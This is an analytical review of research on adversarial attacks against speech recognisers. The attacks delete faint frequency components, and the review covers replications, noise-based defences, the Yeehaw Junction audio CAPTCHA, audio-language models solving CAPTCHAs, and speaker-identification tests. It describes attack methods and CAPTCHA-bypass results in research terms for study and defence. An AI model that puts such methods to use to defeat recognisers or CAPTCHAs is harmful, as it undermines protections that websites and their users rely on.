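In 2022, Raphael Olivier and Bhiksha Raj of Carnegie Mellon University ran the Fourier version of the deletion attack on seven recognisers, most of them newer designs than those in the 2019 paper. Their study, *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, used the "clean" test recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. Two recognisers were LSTMs (recurrent networks that carry information forward from earlier frames), two were Transformers, and three were versions of wav2vec 2.0. On unaltered recordings, the recognisers' WERs ranged from 2.9 to 6.3 per cent.

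Abdullah and colleagues searched, word by word, for a deletion that made the recogniser fail. Olivier and Raj instead chose a signal-to-noise ratio in advance, deleted the weakest components until the recording reached that ratio, and counted the errors. This is a fairer test of the hypothesis because a recogniser can pass it, and it gives every recogniser the same altered recordings.

Deletions that left the SNR above 20 decibels did not raise the WER significantly. These recognisers therefore worked about as well without the weakest components, up to about 1 per cent of a recording's energy. Stronger deletions caused errors, but Olivier and Raj say that people can easily hear those deletions.

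### How errors rise with the amount deleted

Olivier and Raj published their results as curves. Exact figures come from Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, who needed altered recordings to test a method for detecting attacks. They deleted the weakest frequencies up to a fixed share of the total energy:

Σ |fₖ|² over the deleted frequencies ≤ 10^(−SNR/10) · Σ |fₖ|² over all frequencies

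Settings of 25, 15 and 10 decibels therefore remove up to about 0.3, 3 and 10 per cent of the energy. The table gives the word error rate at each setting.

| Recogniser | Unaltered | 25 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 17.8% | 21.0% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| LSTM, English | 4.2% | 7.3% | 21.0% | 49.9% |
| LSTM with language model, English | 2.9% | 5.3% | 19.9% | 49.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 5.1% | 5.1% | 22.0% | 62.4% |
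| wav2vec 2.0, German | 10.3% | 10.6% | 26.7% | 49.3% |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 6.2% | 8.5% | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Transformer, English | 2.2% | 4.0% | 13.7% | 40.7% |

The figures for altered speech are averages over 100 recordings, while the figures for unaltered speech cover the full test sets, so a difference of a point or two may only reflect which recordings the authors chose. At 25 decibels, the WER rose by at most about 3 points. At 15 decibels, it was 2.5 to 7 times the unaltered rate. Pizarro and colleagues considered only the 10-decibel setting a real threat to the recognisers.

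The two studies agree, but they are not fully independent. Both used recognisers from SpeechBrain, an open-source toolkit, and both tested English on LibriSpeech.

### Whether this contradicts the 2019 result

Olivier and Raj warn that their results are hard to compare with those of Abdullah and colleagues, who used poorer recordings and a different measure of distortion.

The German and Italian results offer a rough check on whether deletion does more harm to poor recordings. The recordings came from Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection in which some recordings have background noise or were made on low-quality equipment (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024, *Speech Robust Bench*). Deletion at 25 decibels added only 0.3 points to the German WER and about 3 to the Italian. At 10 decibels, the German recogniser did about as well as the English LSTMs. Recording quality had no obvious effect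 here, though the languages and models also differ.

The difference in measurement probably matters more. Depending on the scale of the recordings, the 2019 deletions may have lowered the SNR to about 6 decibels or less, and the later studies also found many errors at 10 decibels. The 2019 recognisers also had no sentence context to use. So the results need not conflict. Strong deletion caused errors in every recogniser, and mild deletion caused few in the later studies.

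Neither Olivier and Raj nor Pizarro and colleagues report a listening test, so they leave open how well people understand the altered speech. Olivier and Raj treat 20 decibels as a rough limit for noise that does not disturb comprehension, and estimate that noise becomes imperceptible at 30 to 40 decibels. People can hear the stronger deletions, which counts against the 2019 claim that the changes were imperceptible, but not against the hypothesis, which concerns comprehension. Testing the hypothesis would require measuring how many words people get right at 10 to 15 decibels, where these recognisers got between about a seventh and three quarters of the words wrong.

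People might have trouble there too. An SNR for a whole recording mostly reflects its loud parts, so Pizarro and colleagues also report a segmental SNR, which is the average of the SNRs of short segments. For the English recordings, an overall SNR of 10 decibels corresponded to a segmental SNR of 1.3 decibels. At 1.3 decibels, the change has about three quarters as much energy as the speech in the same segment. Pauses lower the average, but so do soft consonants. A component that is much quieter than the loudest vowel in a sentence may be the main part of an "f", and a listener may need it.

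### Deletion compared with other changes of similar size

Pizarro and colleagues attacked the same seven recognisers in two other ways. One attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the inner workings of a network to calculate the small change that most increases its error. At an SNR of 25 decibels, PGD produced WERs of 90 to 126 per cent, while deleting the faintest components at the same setting produced WERs of 4 to 21 per cent. These recognisers are therefore extremely sensitive to some small changes, but not to the loss of their faintest input.

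The other attack, a genetic one, needs no knowledge of the recogniser's inner workings. It makes many slightly altered copies of a recording, keeps those that most increase the recogniser's error, and makes further copies from them. On the three English recognisers it gave WERs of 22.9, 20.7 and 15.9 per cent, at segmental SNRs of 6.6, 7.0 and 9.2 decibels. Deletion at the 15-decibel setting gave 21.0, 19.9 and 13.7 per cent, at a segmental SNR of 6.1 decibels. Deleting the faintest components therefore harmed these recognisers no more than a change of similar or smaller size that did not target them.

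The genetic attack is an imperfect control for the hypothesis because it selects changes for the harm they do, and ordinary noise of the same strength would probably do less harm. The Mandarin Transformer also gave a different result. Both attacks raised its WER to 44 per cent, but deletion did so with a much smaller change, at a segmental SNR of 11.1 decibels, compared with 4.4 for the genetic attack.

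### Playing altered recordings to other services

The 2019 paper only estimated transfer, but Abdullah and a partly different group measured it in *Attacks as Defenses* (2022). They chose 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings that DeepSpeech transcribed well, altered them to fool DeepSpeech, and played the results to services from Google, IBM and Wit.ai. For comparison, they did the same with the Carlini and Wagner attack and a version of PGD, two optimised attacks that use knowledge of the network.

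They converted the original and returned transcripts to phonemes and computed the Levenshtein distance between them, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. A larger distance means a worse transcript.

| Attack on DeepSpeech | Google | IBM | Wit.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 49.3 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.6 | 5.9 | 23.8 |
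| PGD version | 13.6 | 24.5 | 19.8 |

The group concluded that deletion transfers much better than the optimised attacks. But they set no common limit on distortion, so deletion may have transferred better because it changed the recordings much more. They also did not report distances for the unaltered recordings or the average sentence length, which readers need to convert a distance of 49 phonemes into an error rate.

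The near-identical scores for deletion are also suspicious. When any service returns nothing, the distance equals the number of phonemes in the sentence. Three services of different quality would therefore score almost the same if the deletion was so severe that they all returned little or nothing. That would show only that any recogniser fails on a badly damaged recording, which is a much weaker finding than a shared weakness.

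The table from *DistriBlock* supports this reading. Deletion at a fixed strength does not depend on the recogniser, so the three English models received the same kind of altered speech and their scores directly measure transfer. The amount deleted affected the scores far more than the choice of model did. Word error rates across the three models were 41 to 50 per cent at 10 decibels and 4 to 7 per cent at 25 decibels.

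A separate experiment in *Attacks as Defenses* is closer to the original test. Deletion made Google's service fail on more than 90 per cent of recordings of isolated words, letters and digits before the distortion reached the average for GSM. The 2019 result therefore still held for short items three years later, although the GSM limit remains a poor measure of what people can understand.

### Related tests on newer systems

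Nobody appears to have published a test of the deletion attack on Whisper, on other recognisers trained on similarly large datasets, or on language models that accept audio. The 2022 and 2023 results are for an earlier generation of recognisers, and the English models were trained mostly on audiobooks. Researchers have tested newer systems, but on speech that had lost parts of its spectrum in other ways.

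The simplest way to repeat the test is to cut off the high frequencies. Liu, Vunderink and colleagues (2024), in *How Private is Low-Frequency Speech Audio in the Wild?*, wanted to know whether a recording badge could capture the rhythm of conversation without capturing the words. They lowered the sampling rate of recordings in steps from 20,000 Hz to 300 Hz and transcribed them with Whisper. A recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so one sampled at 1,250 Hz keeps nothing above 625 Hz.

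At the highest sampling rate, Whisper's WER was about 10 per cent for conversations at a social event and zero for a woman reading in a quiet setting. At 800 Hz and below, it exceeded 97 per cent for both. But six listeners also struggled with speech sampled at 800 to 2,000 Hz, doing slightly worse than Whisper even after software had estimated and filled in the missing high frequencies. People needed the missing sound too, so Whisper's failure does not support the 2019 hypothesis.

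Shah and colleagues tested many more recognisers, including Whisper and two of Nvidia's, Parakeet and Canary. One group of their tests combined low-pass and high-pass filtering, which remove high and low frequencies respectively, with resampling and changes in volume. They measured how much each change raised the WER, then used software that predicts listeners' quality ratings to adjust the result for how bad the change should sound. The scores are therefore not percentages, and lower is better.

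| Recogniser | Filtering, resampling and volume | White noise |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T, 1.1 billion parameters | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| Whisper large | 12.7 | 2.9 |
| Canary | 18.2 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 39.5 | 26.0 |
| Whisper base | 88.8 | 9.6 |

This processing hurt all five recognisers more than white noise did, relative to how bad the two should sound. One would expect this if recognisers tolerate added sound better than missing sound. The evidence is only suggestive, because the combined score does not show how much of the harm came from filtering, and filters can also remove sounds that people need.

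### Noise suppression

*When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing deletion on recent systems. It studied MetricGAN+, a noise suppressor meant to improve recordings. MetricGAN+ splits a recording into frames and frequencies, multiplies each magnitude by a number set by a neural network, and rebuilds the sound with the original phases. Multiplying by a number close to zero almost deletes the component. The network is trained to score highly on predicted quality and intelligibility, so it should remove sound that matters little to listeners.

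The researchers work for EkaCare, an Indian health technology company. They used 500 recordings of mock medical consultations, either unaltered or with one of nine kinds and levels of noise, and transcribed them with and without suppression. They tested four systems: Whisper large-v3, Parakeet, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, and EkaCare's own Parrotlet-a, which combines Whisper's encoder with a medical language model. Their version of the WER ignores differences in notation, such as "5mg" for "five milligrams".

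Suppression raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of system and condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. With hospital noise at an SNR of 10 decibels, Whisper's error rate rose from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent and Gemini's from 7.3 to 12.3. Even without added noise, suppression raised the four systems' error rates by 1.3 to 3.2 points.

Chondhekar and colleagues offer two possible reasons, which closely match the two explanations for the deletion attack. The suppressor may remove subtle cues that the recognisers use, or it may leave unnatural artefacts that are absent from the recognisers' training data. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these reasons, and it tested only one suppressor. It also included no listeners, so people might also miss words in the processed speech.

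One comparison suggests that lost information does not explain all the errors. After suppression of the strongest white noise, Whisper's error rate was 51.1 per cent and Parrotlet-a's was 22.5 per cent on the same recordings. The recordings must therefore still have contained evidence for many of the words that Whisper got wrong, unless Parrotlet-a guessed those words from its knowledge of medical conversations.

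### What noisier training data should change

Both explanations predict that recognisers trained on more varied speech will cope better with deletion, but they differ about which kind of variety helps.

If recognisers fail because they rely on faint components, training them on noise that masks those components should make them less sensitive to both noise and deletion. If they fail because gaps in the spectrum are unfamiliar, training on noise should help much less, since noise fills gaps rather than creating them. Training on recordings that already contain gaps, such as heavily compressed files, should help more. In that case, a recogniser trained on plenty of noise but few gaps could work well in a loud room and still fail on a clean recording with components missing.

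Google's telephone model resisted deletion better than its standard model in 2019, but this result doesn't show which of these predictions is right, because the telephone model's training calls were both noisy and compressed, according to Abdullah and colleagues. Whisper's training data from the web presumably includes both noise and compression too.

Whisper seems to have learned to discount noise. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026) compares how far damaged sound shifts the internal representations of several audio networks. On a normalised scale, Whisper's encoder scored 0.23 for noise and 0.14 for reverberation, while VGGish, a network not trained to transcribe speech, scored 0.46 and 0.44. These scores describe the encoder's output, not the accuracy of transcripts. Together with Whisper's poor results after noise suppression, they are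 consistent with Whisper coping better with noise than with gaps. But a suppressor working on very noisy speech also removes some of the speech, so those poor results could also arise because Whisper relies on sounds that people do not need.

More data may not be enough in either case. Shah and colleagues found that the number of hours of training speech had only a minor influence on robustness, while larger models tended to be more robust. Whisper base did far worse than Whisper large on filtered and resampled speech, although the two had similar training data. But hours are a crude measure of how varied the training speech is, and a small model may be unable to learn fully from varied recordings.

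To separate the explanations, researchers could train two copies of one recogniser, one on speech with added noise and the other on speech with gaps cut in it, and then run the deletion attack on both. A much easier first step would be to delete components from LibriSpeech at 25, 15 and 10 decibels and transcribe the results with current systems. This requires no access to the systems' inner workings.

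## Restoring recognition by adding noise, and the audio CAPTCHAs that followed

The 2019 paper attributed the recognisers' failures to a learned dependence on faint components. Three years later, in *Attacks as Defenses*, Abdullah and several of the same co-authors explained the success of their own attack differently. They wrote that sounds with no energy at all at some frequencies do not occur in nature, so training recordings do not contain them, and a recogniser that receives one gets the words wrong. If this unfamiliar-input explanation is right, filling the empty frequencies with meaningless sound should restore recognition.

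The group tested this because they wanted to use the deletion attack to protect audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles that websites set to keep out automated programs. An attacker could add noise to a puzzle before sending it to a recogniser, and if the noise undid the deletion, the protection would fail.

### The noise test

The researchers chose items typical of audio CAPTCHAs: the 26 letters of the alphabet, ten digits and 20 common words, with ten recordings of each. They kept only recordings that the commercial recognisers (Microsoft Azure, Google, IBM and Wit.ai) transcribed correctly before any alteration, which gave about 560 files.

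After deleting the weakest frequencies, the researchers added white noise at 46 levels, from 0.001 to 20 per cent of the recording's peak amplitude. They generated the noise five times at each level, making 230 noisy versions of every altered recording. If the noise defeated the attack, they could delete more frequencies and try again. The whole procedure took six rounds of 230 queries, or 1,380 per recording.

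Distortion was again limited to the average error of a GSM phone call, although the authors concede that such measures poorly predict what people understand. Google's service failed on more than 90 per cent of the recordings without noise but succeeded on 50 per cent with it. Azure and IBM showed the same pattern, but Wit.ai did not. The authors could not say why, because Wit.ai's workings are not public.

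The final version of *Attacks as Defenses*, published in 2023, calls its authors' earlier attack "broken". It advises against using the attack for CAPTCHAs or for any purpose proposed in the original paper, which would include hiding telephone calls from automated surveillance.

The comparison behind this verdict was uneven, though. With noise, the attack counted as a success only if all 230 versions produced an empty transcript. The authors describe the baseline without noise as "similar", but they report its result as the share of recordings that Google mistranscribed, which suggests that any wrong transcript counted. If so, the test with noise was stricter, regardless of how noise affects recognition, because the attack had to defeat 230 attempts and a wrong word no longer counted as a success.

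The number of attempts alone could greatly affect the result. Suppose that noise hardly helped, and that a recogniser returned nothing for 99 per cent of the noisy versions. If the versions failed independently, all 230 would fail with a probability of 0.99²³⁰, or about 10 per cent, so the attack would appear to be defeated on nine recordings out of ten. To succeed on half of the recordings, it would have to make the recogniser return nothing for 99.7 per cent of the versions. In practice, versions of the same recording tend to fail together, so the real effect must be smaller.

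The result was also almost guaranteed. Noise at 0.001 per cent of the peak is smaller than the rounding step of ordinary 16-bit audio, so the quietest of the 230 versions were practically the same as the recording without noise. A recogniser that transcribed that recording would almost certainly transcribe at least one of these versions.

A fairer baseline would also have allowed 230 attempts, for example with tiny changes in volume or timing that leave the gaps empty. The paper reports neither this baseline nor how often each level of noise produced the correct word, which would also be useful to know. Still, the attack could delete more in response to the noise, and at the limit it failed on about half of the recordings instead of fewer than a tenth. So the noise did more than restore recognition of recordings that Google had only just misrecognised.

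### A worked example

A signal of eight samples shows how a little noise can undo most of the numerical effect of a deletion. It consists of a strong wave that completes one cycle and a weak one that completes three:

x(n) = cos(2πn/8) + 0.03 · cos(6πn/8), for n = 0, …, 7

The DFT gives the two waves magnitudes of 4 and 0.12. Each also has a mirror image of equal size, which the attack treats the same way. With a discard threshold of 4 per cent of the strongest magnitude, or 0.16, the attack deletes the weak wave and keeps the strong one. The resulting SNR is 20 · log₁₀(1/0.03), or 30.5 decibels. This is a smaller change than the 25-decibel deletions in *DistriBlock*, which added at most about 3 points to the error rates.

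A recogniser that takes logarithms receives a more extreme input. The table gives the natural logarithm of each wave's power (its squared magnitude), with the power floored at 10⁻¹⁰ for empty frequencies.

| Stage | Strong wave | Weak wave |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.77 | −4.24 |
| After deletion | 2.77 | −23.03 |
| After adding noise | 2.77 | about −7.13 |

The noise in the last row has a standard deviation of σ = 0.01. White noise gives each frequency an average power of Nσ², here 8 × 0.0001 = 0.0008, whose logarithm is −7.13. The power in any single burst of noise will be somewhat above or below this average. Deletion lowered the entry by 18.8, and the noise brings it back to within 2.9 of its original value.

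The noise is 37 decibels below the strong wave and has less than a quarter of the energy of the weak wave that the attack deleted. It contains no trace of the weak wave. If two words differed only in that wave, their recordings would be identical after the deletion, and no amount of noise could make them distinguishable again.

The holes are shallower than this in a real recogniser. The attack can compute one DFT over a whole recording, and if the recording lasts a second, the frequencies are 1 Hz apart. The recogniser's short frames and mel bands have much coarser frequency resolution, so deleting a single frequency between two surviving ones leaves no visible gap. A band becomes nearly empty only when the attack removes a wide range of frequencies, as it might above the main formants of a vowel. Even then, some energy leaks in from strong frequencies nearby.

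Saving the file also fills the gap slightly. In the example, rounding to 16 bits would by itself raise the empty entry from −23.0 to about −21.2. The example is artificial because its other frequencies were empty from the start, whereas natural speech has some energy at almost every frequency. The drop in a real recogniser's features could therefore be anything from negligible to very large, and the authors did not measure it.

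### What the recovery says about the two explanations

Noise generated without reference to the words cannot add information about them. In the notation of information theory, let W be the spoken word, Y the recording after deletion and Z the same recording with noise added. Then

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If a recogniser fails on Y but transcribes Z correctly, the sound that survived deletion must have been enough for it, apart from lucky guesses. The deleted components were not necessary, and their absence did harm only because of what it did to the input. For the recordings that recovered, this is strong evidence for the unfamiliar-input explanation.

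A second piece of evidence comes from the group's later listening study, which included recordings from the deletion attack that had enough sound removed to fool a recogniser even with noise added. The listeners got an average of 3.09 words wrong in phrases of three or four words, and more than 55 per cent of them left the answer blank. Deleting that much sound therefore made the speech unintelligible to people too, which undermines the 2019 hypothesis that machines need some components of speech that people do not. However, the strict rule about 230 versions may have forced the attack to delete more than it otherwise needed to, so the study does not show that people and recognisers fail at the same point.

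The recognisers may still rely partly on sounds that people do not need. Even with the added noise, about half of the recordings fooled Google at the distortion limit, and at least some of them may have lost sound that it was using. Alternatively, the noise itself may have caused errors or failed to make the gaps look natural. Wit.ai's different result could mean that it relied more on the deleted sound or that it copes badly with noise.

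A retraining experiment in *Attacks as Defenses* also suggests that deletion removes something useful. The researchers deleted weak frequencies from recordings and clipped the strongest ones, then trained small networks on only these altered recordings to recognise single letters, digits and words. The alteration was therefore not new to the networks when they were tested. With the same clipping, the best accuracy fell from 51 per cent at a deletion setting of 2 per cent to 41 per cent at a setting of 5 per cent. The same kind of network reached 85 per cent on ordinary speech.

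Unfamiliarity can't easily explain the drop from 51 to 41 per cent. The networks may have lost information about the words, or, as the authors suggest, the altered speech may be harder to learn from because the attack deletes different frequencies from two recordings of the same word. Either way, the result does not show that ordinary recognisers use the missing information. Nor does it show that people could do without it, since nobody tested listeners at the same settings.

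Noise removal still causes problems for recent systems. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *RSA-Bench* that audio-language models, which accept a recording together with written instructions, are highly sensitive to the artefacts it leaves behind. This finding fits both explanations, as do Chondhekar and colleagues' results on noise suppression.

A cleaner noise test would compare four versions of each recording: the original, the original with noise, a version with the components deleted, and that version with the same noise. The noise should be as strong as the removed sound, and each recogniser should get one attempt at each version. If a recogniser did worse on the noisy version with deletions than on the noisy original, the difference would be an estimate of how much the deleted components mattered. Equal results would give no sign that it had needed them. People could listen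 to the same four versions.

The 2022 test falls short of this design, but it is the most direct evidence so far on why the attack works. For short items and at least three commercial recognisers, the gaps themselves probably caused a large share of the errors. We can't tell from the test how large, because the noisy condition gave the recognisers many more chances.

### Yeehaw Junction

A CAPTCHA, short for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart, should be easy for people and hard for software. Websites offer audio versions mainly for people who cannot see the visual ones. By 2022 the audio versions had largely stopped working. The group cites attacks that broke them 91 per cent of the time, and a study in which the intended users passed less than half the time.

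An attacker usually splits the puzzle into separate sounds and sends each to a commercial recogniser. Wrong transcripts can still help the attacker. If the recogniser returns "too", the attacker enters 2. If it regularly returns "crown" for the same digit, the attacker can learn that "crown" means 2. The group therefore wanted a method to make recognisers return nothing.

Their method, Yeehaw Junction, begins with the same deletion of weak frequencies. It then clips the spectrum by lowering every frequency stronger than a set ceiling to that ceiling. Finally, it adds white noise, sends the result to a recogniser, and uses a binary search to find the mildest clipping that still produces an empty transcript. Because the noise is already present during this search, an attacker should gain little by adding more.

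The clipping relies on how people recognise vowels. The vowel in "hat" has its first formant at about 585 Hz and its second at about 1,710 Hz, so the distance between them is 1.9 times the first. Both values vary from speaker to speaker, but the authors argue that the relation between them identifies the vowel. Clipping lowers the formant peaks without moving them, so a listener should still recognise the vowel as long as the peaks stand out from the frequencies around them. A recogniser trained on natural speech has not been trained on flattened peaks, and adding random noise will not restore them.

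This argument also relies on unfamiliar input, but it concerns the strongest parts of speech, so the success of clipping is not evidence that recognisers depend on faint components. The added noise also fills the gaps left by the deletion step. Clipping was not tested without deletion, so it is unclear whether deletion still contributes anything.

### The estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁵

To see whether the puzzles would work against an unknown recogniser, the researchers altered 560 recordings to make one service return no text, then ran them through the other three. The table gives the share of recordings for which each of those three still returned some text, so a lower figure means the alterations transferred better.

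| Made to silence | Text from Azure | Text from Google | Text from IBM | Text from Wit.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | – | 7% | 3% | 19% |
| Google | 46% | – | 4% | 24% |
| IBM | 69% | 18% | – | 36% |
| Wit.ai | 57% | 24% | 3% | – |

Recordings made for Azure transferred best, but they also needed the most clipping and had the lowest sound quality. As with the deletion attack, successful transfer may depend mainly on how badly the recordings were damaged.

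In the worst case for these recordings, Wit.ai returned some text for 19 per cent of them. The authors assume a puzzle of six characters and calculate the chance of breaking it as

(1 − 0.81)⁶ = 0.19⁶ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵

which they give as 4 × 10⁻⁵. The group's conference talk on *Attacks as Defenses* presents this as a 0.004 per cent vulnerability to bots, compared with 100 per cent for Google's reCAPTCHA.

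The multiplication is valid only if success on each character is independent of success on the others. In a real puzzle, the six characters may share a voice, a noise level and a clipping setting, and they all go to the same recogniser, so one that recognises the first character is more likely to recognise the rest. If all six succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 19 per cent. The true chance lies between that and the multiplied figure, which is about 4,000 times smaller. However, the estimate counts every non-empty transcript as correct, and some of them must have been wrong.

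The length of the puzzle matters almost as much. The authors call six items the most common length, but in the *Attacks as Defenses* survey, several commercial services use four to six, and the current versions of reCAPTCHA use three words. With three items, the same formula gives 0.7 per cent, about 150 times the published figure.

The retrained networks give a still less favourable estimate. At 51 per cent accuracy per item, an attacker would solve 0.51⁶, or about 1.8 per cent, of six-character puzzles. That exceeds the paper's own threshold of 1 per cent for a successful attack. The paper suggests that a website could vary the settings within a puzzle, which would force the attacker to train for the heaviest deletion. Accuracy per item would then be 41 per cent, and the attacker would solve about 0.5 per cent of puzzles.

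The researchers also tried to undo the alteration with WaveGuard, a defence that reprocesses a recording in one of five ways before transcription. It recovered some text from 0.1 to 17 per cent of the items, depending on the process. But they had created these items by running their search against a recogniser that already used WaveGuard, so a low rate was to be expected. They also point out that WaveGuard's designers intended it for a different family of attacks.

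### How well people understood the puzzles

In the listening study, 201 people recruited on Mechanical Turk each transcribed a phrase from Yeehaw Junction, one from reCAPTCHA and one from the noise-resistant version of the deletion attack. The researchers counted the word changes needed to turn each answer into the correct phrase.

| Source of the phrase | Average number of word errors | Standard deviation |
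|---|---|---|
| Yeehaw Junction | 1.21 | 1.69 |
| reCAPTCHA | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Deletion attack, made to resist noise | 3.09 | 1.45 |

Yeehaw Junction did slightly but significantly better than reCAPTCHA (p < 0.05), and nobody left an answer blank. Google's recogniser transcribed the reCAPTCHA phrases but none of the others, so on these phrases people understood much of what it could not.

The phrases were intelligible only in a relative sense, since an average of 1.21 errors in a phrase of three or four words is an error rate of 30 to 40 per cent. A website would reject an answer with even one wrong word, and the researchers do not report how many people got a whole phrase right. They had no unaltered phrases for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the errors came from the processing and how many from careless typing. They also used only four phrases from each source, so the small advantage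 over reCAPTCHA could depend on which phrases they picked.

### Audio CAPTCHAs and current models

Audio-language models have since made such puzzles much easier for machines. For *When Being Wrong Is Right*, Bao, Dai and colleagues (2026) rebuilt nine earlier audio CAPTCHAs, including Yeehaw Junction, and generated 100 puzzles of each type. They tested seven models on these, including OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni. In the simplest attack, the model received only the recording with its spoken instructions. Other attacks added a written prompt, an explanation of the design or a solved example, or took a majority vote over several answers.

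The best combination of model and attack solved between 45 and 100 per cent of the puzzles, depending on the type. At least one attack therefore solved 45 per cent or more of the Yeehaw Junction puzzles, roughly ten thousand times the rate its designers had estimated. Picking the best of about 50 combinations exaggerates the machines' success, but it cannot explain a difference of that size.

The same researchers asked 50 native English speakers to solve one puzzle of each type. The table compares five of them.

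| Puzzle | What the listener hears | People who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Letters and digits, two seconds apart | 94% |
| Yeehaw Junction | Speech after deletion, clipping and added noise | 24% |
| Control | Letters and digits with background noise and changing pitch and speed | 18% |
| aaeCAPTCHA | Speech with changes optimised to fool a recogniser | 12% |
| Volcano | Digits with components deleted, mixed with very faint digits | 6% |

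With 12 successes in 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Yeehaw Junction runs from about 14 to 37 per cent. So people did worse than the best machine attack, even though this kind of speech was meant to favour them.

Part of this gap may have little to do with hearing. Pauses and Control set the same transcription task, but Pauses gives the listener two seconds between characters. Their pass rates differ greatly, which suggests that people often fail because they cannot remember and type the characters in time, a problem that a model does not have. The rebuilt puzzles may also have been harsher than the originals. A comparison of hearing alone would need to present the sounds one at a time, as the noise test did for recognisers.

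Volcano bears most directly on the 2019 hypothesis. Its designers removed components from a spoken digit until a recogniser could no longer transcribe it, then joined it to another digit that was too quiet for most people to recognise but clear enough for the recogniser. The correct answer contains only the digits with components removed. At least one current model solved 45 per cent or more of the puzzles, so it could recognise those digits and leave out the quiet ones. Evidently, not all recognisers share the older one's difficulty with deleted components.

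*Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces IllusionAudio, a CAPTCHA that, according to Bao and colleagues, relies on people understanding sine-wave speech better than machines do. They left it out of their comparison because its code was not public. Many unprepared listeners do not recognise sine-wave speech as speech, so such a CAPTCHA would probably have to give its users some practice first.

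Bao and colleagues instead accept what people typically hear as the correct answer, even when it is physically wrong. In their counting puzzle, YINGCHEN, listeners report how many sounds they hear in a sequence of ten. Some are too low or too quiet to hear, and others contain a silent gap of a few milliseconds that people do not notice. A machine that detects every sound and gap should therefore count too many. In a second puzzle, HIPI, listeners judge whether each of four sounds seems to rise, seems to fall, has no clear trend or is mostly noise. This puzzle uses illusions such as a tone that appears to rise forever.

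People passed YINGCHEN 90 per cent of the time and HIPI 78 per cent. The best machine attacks reached 17 and 19 per cent. But the answer to YINGCHEN is always a number from two to eight, each equally likely, so a program that always answered "five" would pass about 14 per cent of the time. That is far above the 1 per cent that Abdullah's group regarded as a successful attack. Requiring both puzzles cut the machines' best score to 3 per cent, while 76 per cent of people still passed.

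The paper's figures give little support to its claim that machines fail these puzzles because they tend to report what is physically in the recording. When the models received only the audio of the counting puzzle, fewer than half of each model's rejected answers were too high, and for three of the seven models none were. In HIPI, random guessing among the four labels would match the physical facts about 25 per cent of the time, and only one model consistently did better. Most of the models seem to have failed because they analysed the sounds poorly, and a later model might analyse them well. The puzzles would then work only if machines had not learned to predict what people hear.

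## Voice identification and the cues that identify a speaker

The noise tests and CAPTCHAs were about recognising words, but the 2019 hypothesis also covers machines that identify the speaker. Abdullah and colleagues tested this part on Microsoft's Azure Speaker Identification, a commercial service.

### The test on Azure

The researchers trained the service on seven sentences from each of 20 TIMIT speakers, ten men and ten women. They kept each speaker's other three sentences, 60 in total, for the attack. As in the transcription tests on TIMIT, they altered one phoneme at a time. An attack succeeded if Azure gave the altered sentence a different label from the original.

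As with the speech recognisers, attacks on vowels succeeded most often. The SSA version succeeded against Azure more often than the DFT version, but it needed a high discard threshold for every phoneme, whereas the DFT version worked at lower thresholds except on some vowels. The SSA threshold applies to eigenvalues and the DFT threshold to the strengths of frequencies, and the paper gives no MSE for this test, so it is unclear which version changed the sound more. The paper is also inconsistent about stealth. It suggests that the DFT version could be stealthier on well-chosen phonemes, but then describes SSA as stealthier even though it needs larger changes.

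The researchers estimate that altering about one phoneme in 33, or one every eight words, would make a wrong identification highly likely. The paper does not explain how they reached this figure, which may only reflect how the test was set up. They altered one phoneme per sentence, and the TIMIT sentences they used average about 32 phonemes, which gives roughly the same rate. On a real call, a system could combine evidence from many sentences, and the test does not show how often it would fail in that case.

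The test did not control for damage other than the loss of faint components. Azure learned each voice from only seven short sentences, so some of its decisions may have been close enough for any small change to a vowel to alter them. The paper also does not report Azure's accuracy on the unaltered sentences, and a change from a wrong label to the right one would have counted as a success. The results show that Azure's answers were easy to change, but not that the loss of faint components changed them.

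A system that identifies speakers should depend on vowels, because they carry the pitch of the voice and the resonances of the vocal tract. The vulnerability of vowels is therefore not a sign of a defect either.

### Recognising a voice after deletion

Abdullah and colleagues also argue that voice identification systems rely on sounds that people do not need. But they did not ask their listeners who was speaking, and a sound that does not help people understand the words may still help them recognise a voice.

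People may need the higher formants to recognise a speaker but not to understand the words. Listeners identify a vowel mainly from its first two formants. *Familiarity and Voice Representation* cites research proposing that pitch and the third and fourth formants convey the identity of a familiar speaker, and a study of professional impersonators that points to the distance between the fourth and fifth formants. These higher formants are usually much weaker than the first two, so an attack that deletes faint components is likely to remove them early. Listeners might then understand every word but no longer recognise the speaker. If machines also failed to identify the speaker, the hypothesis would be wrong about voice identification, even if listeners transcribed the words perfectly.

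Some evidence suggests that altering a voice makes it harder to recognise. According to *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices*, filtering or shifting acoustic cues generally reduces recognition of familiar voices. *Talker identification under adverse auditory conditions* also found that poor listening conditions significantly impaired identification, although it tested only four talkers, all women. Neither result concerns deleting faint components, but given both, it is unsafe to assume that a voice remains recognisable just because the words remain clear.

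The Azure test altered only one phoneme per sentence, which left some 30 intact phonemes from the same voice. People would probably still recognise the speaker, so Azure was probably more sensitive to the change than a person would have been. It is much less certain whether people could recognise a speaker after deletion throughout a recording.

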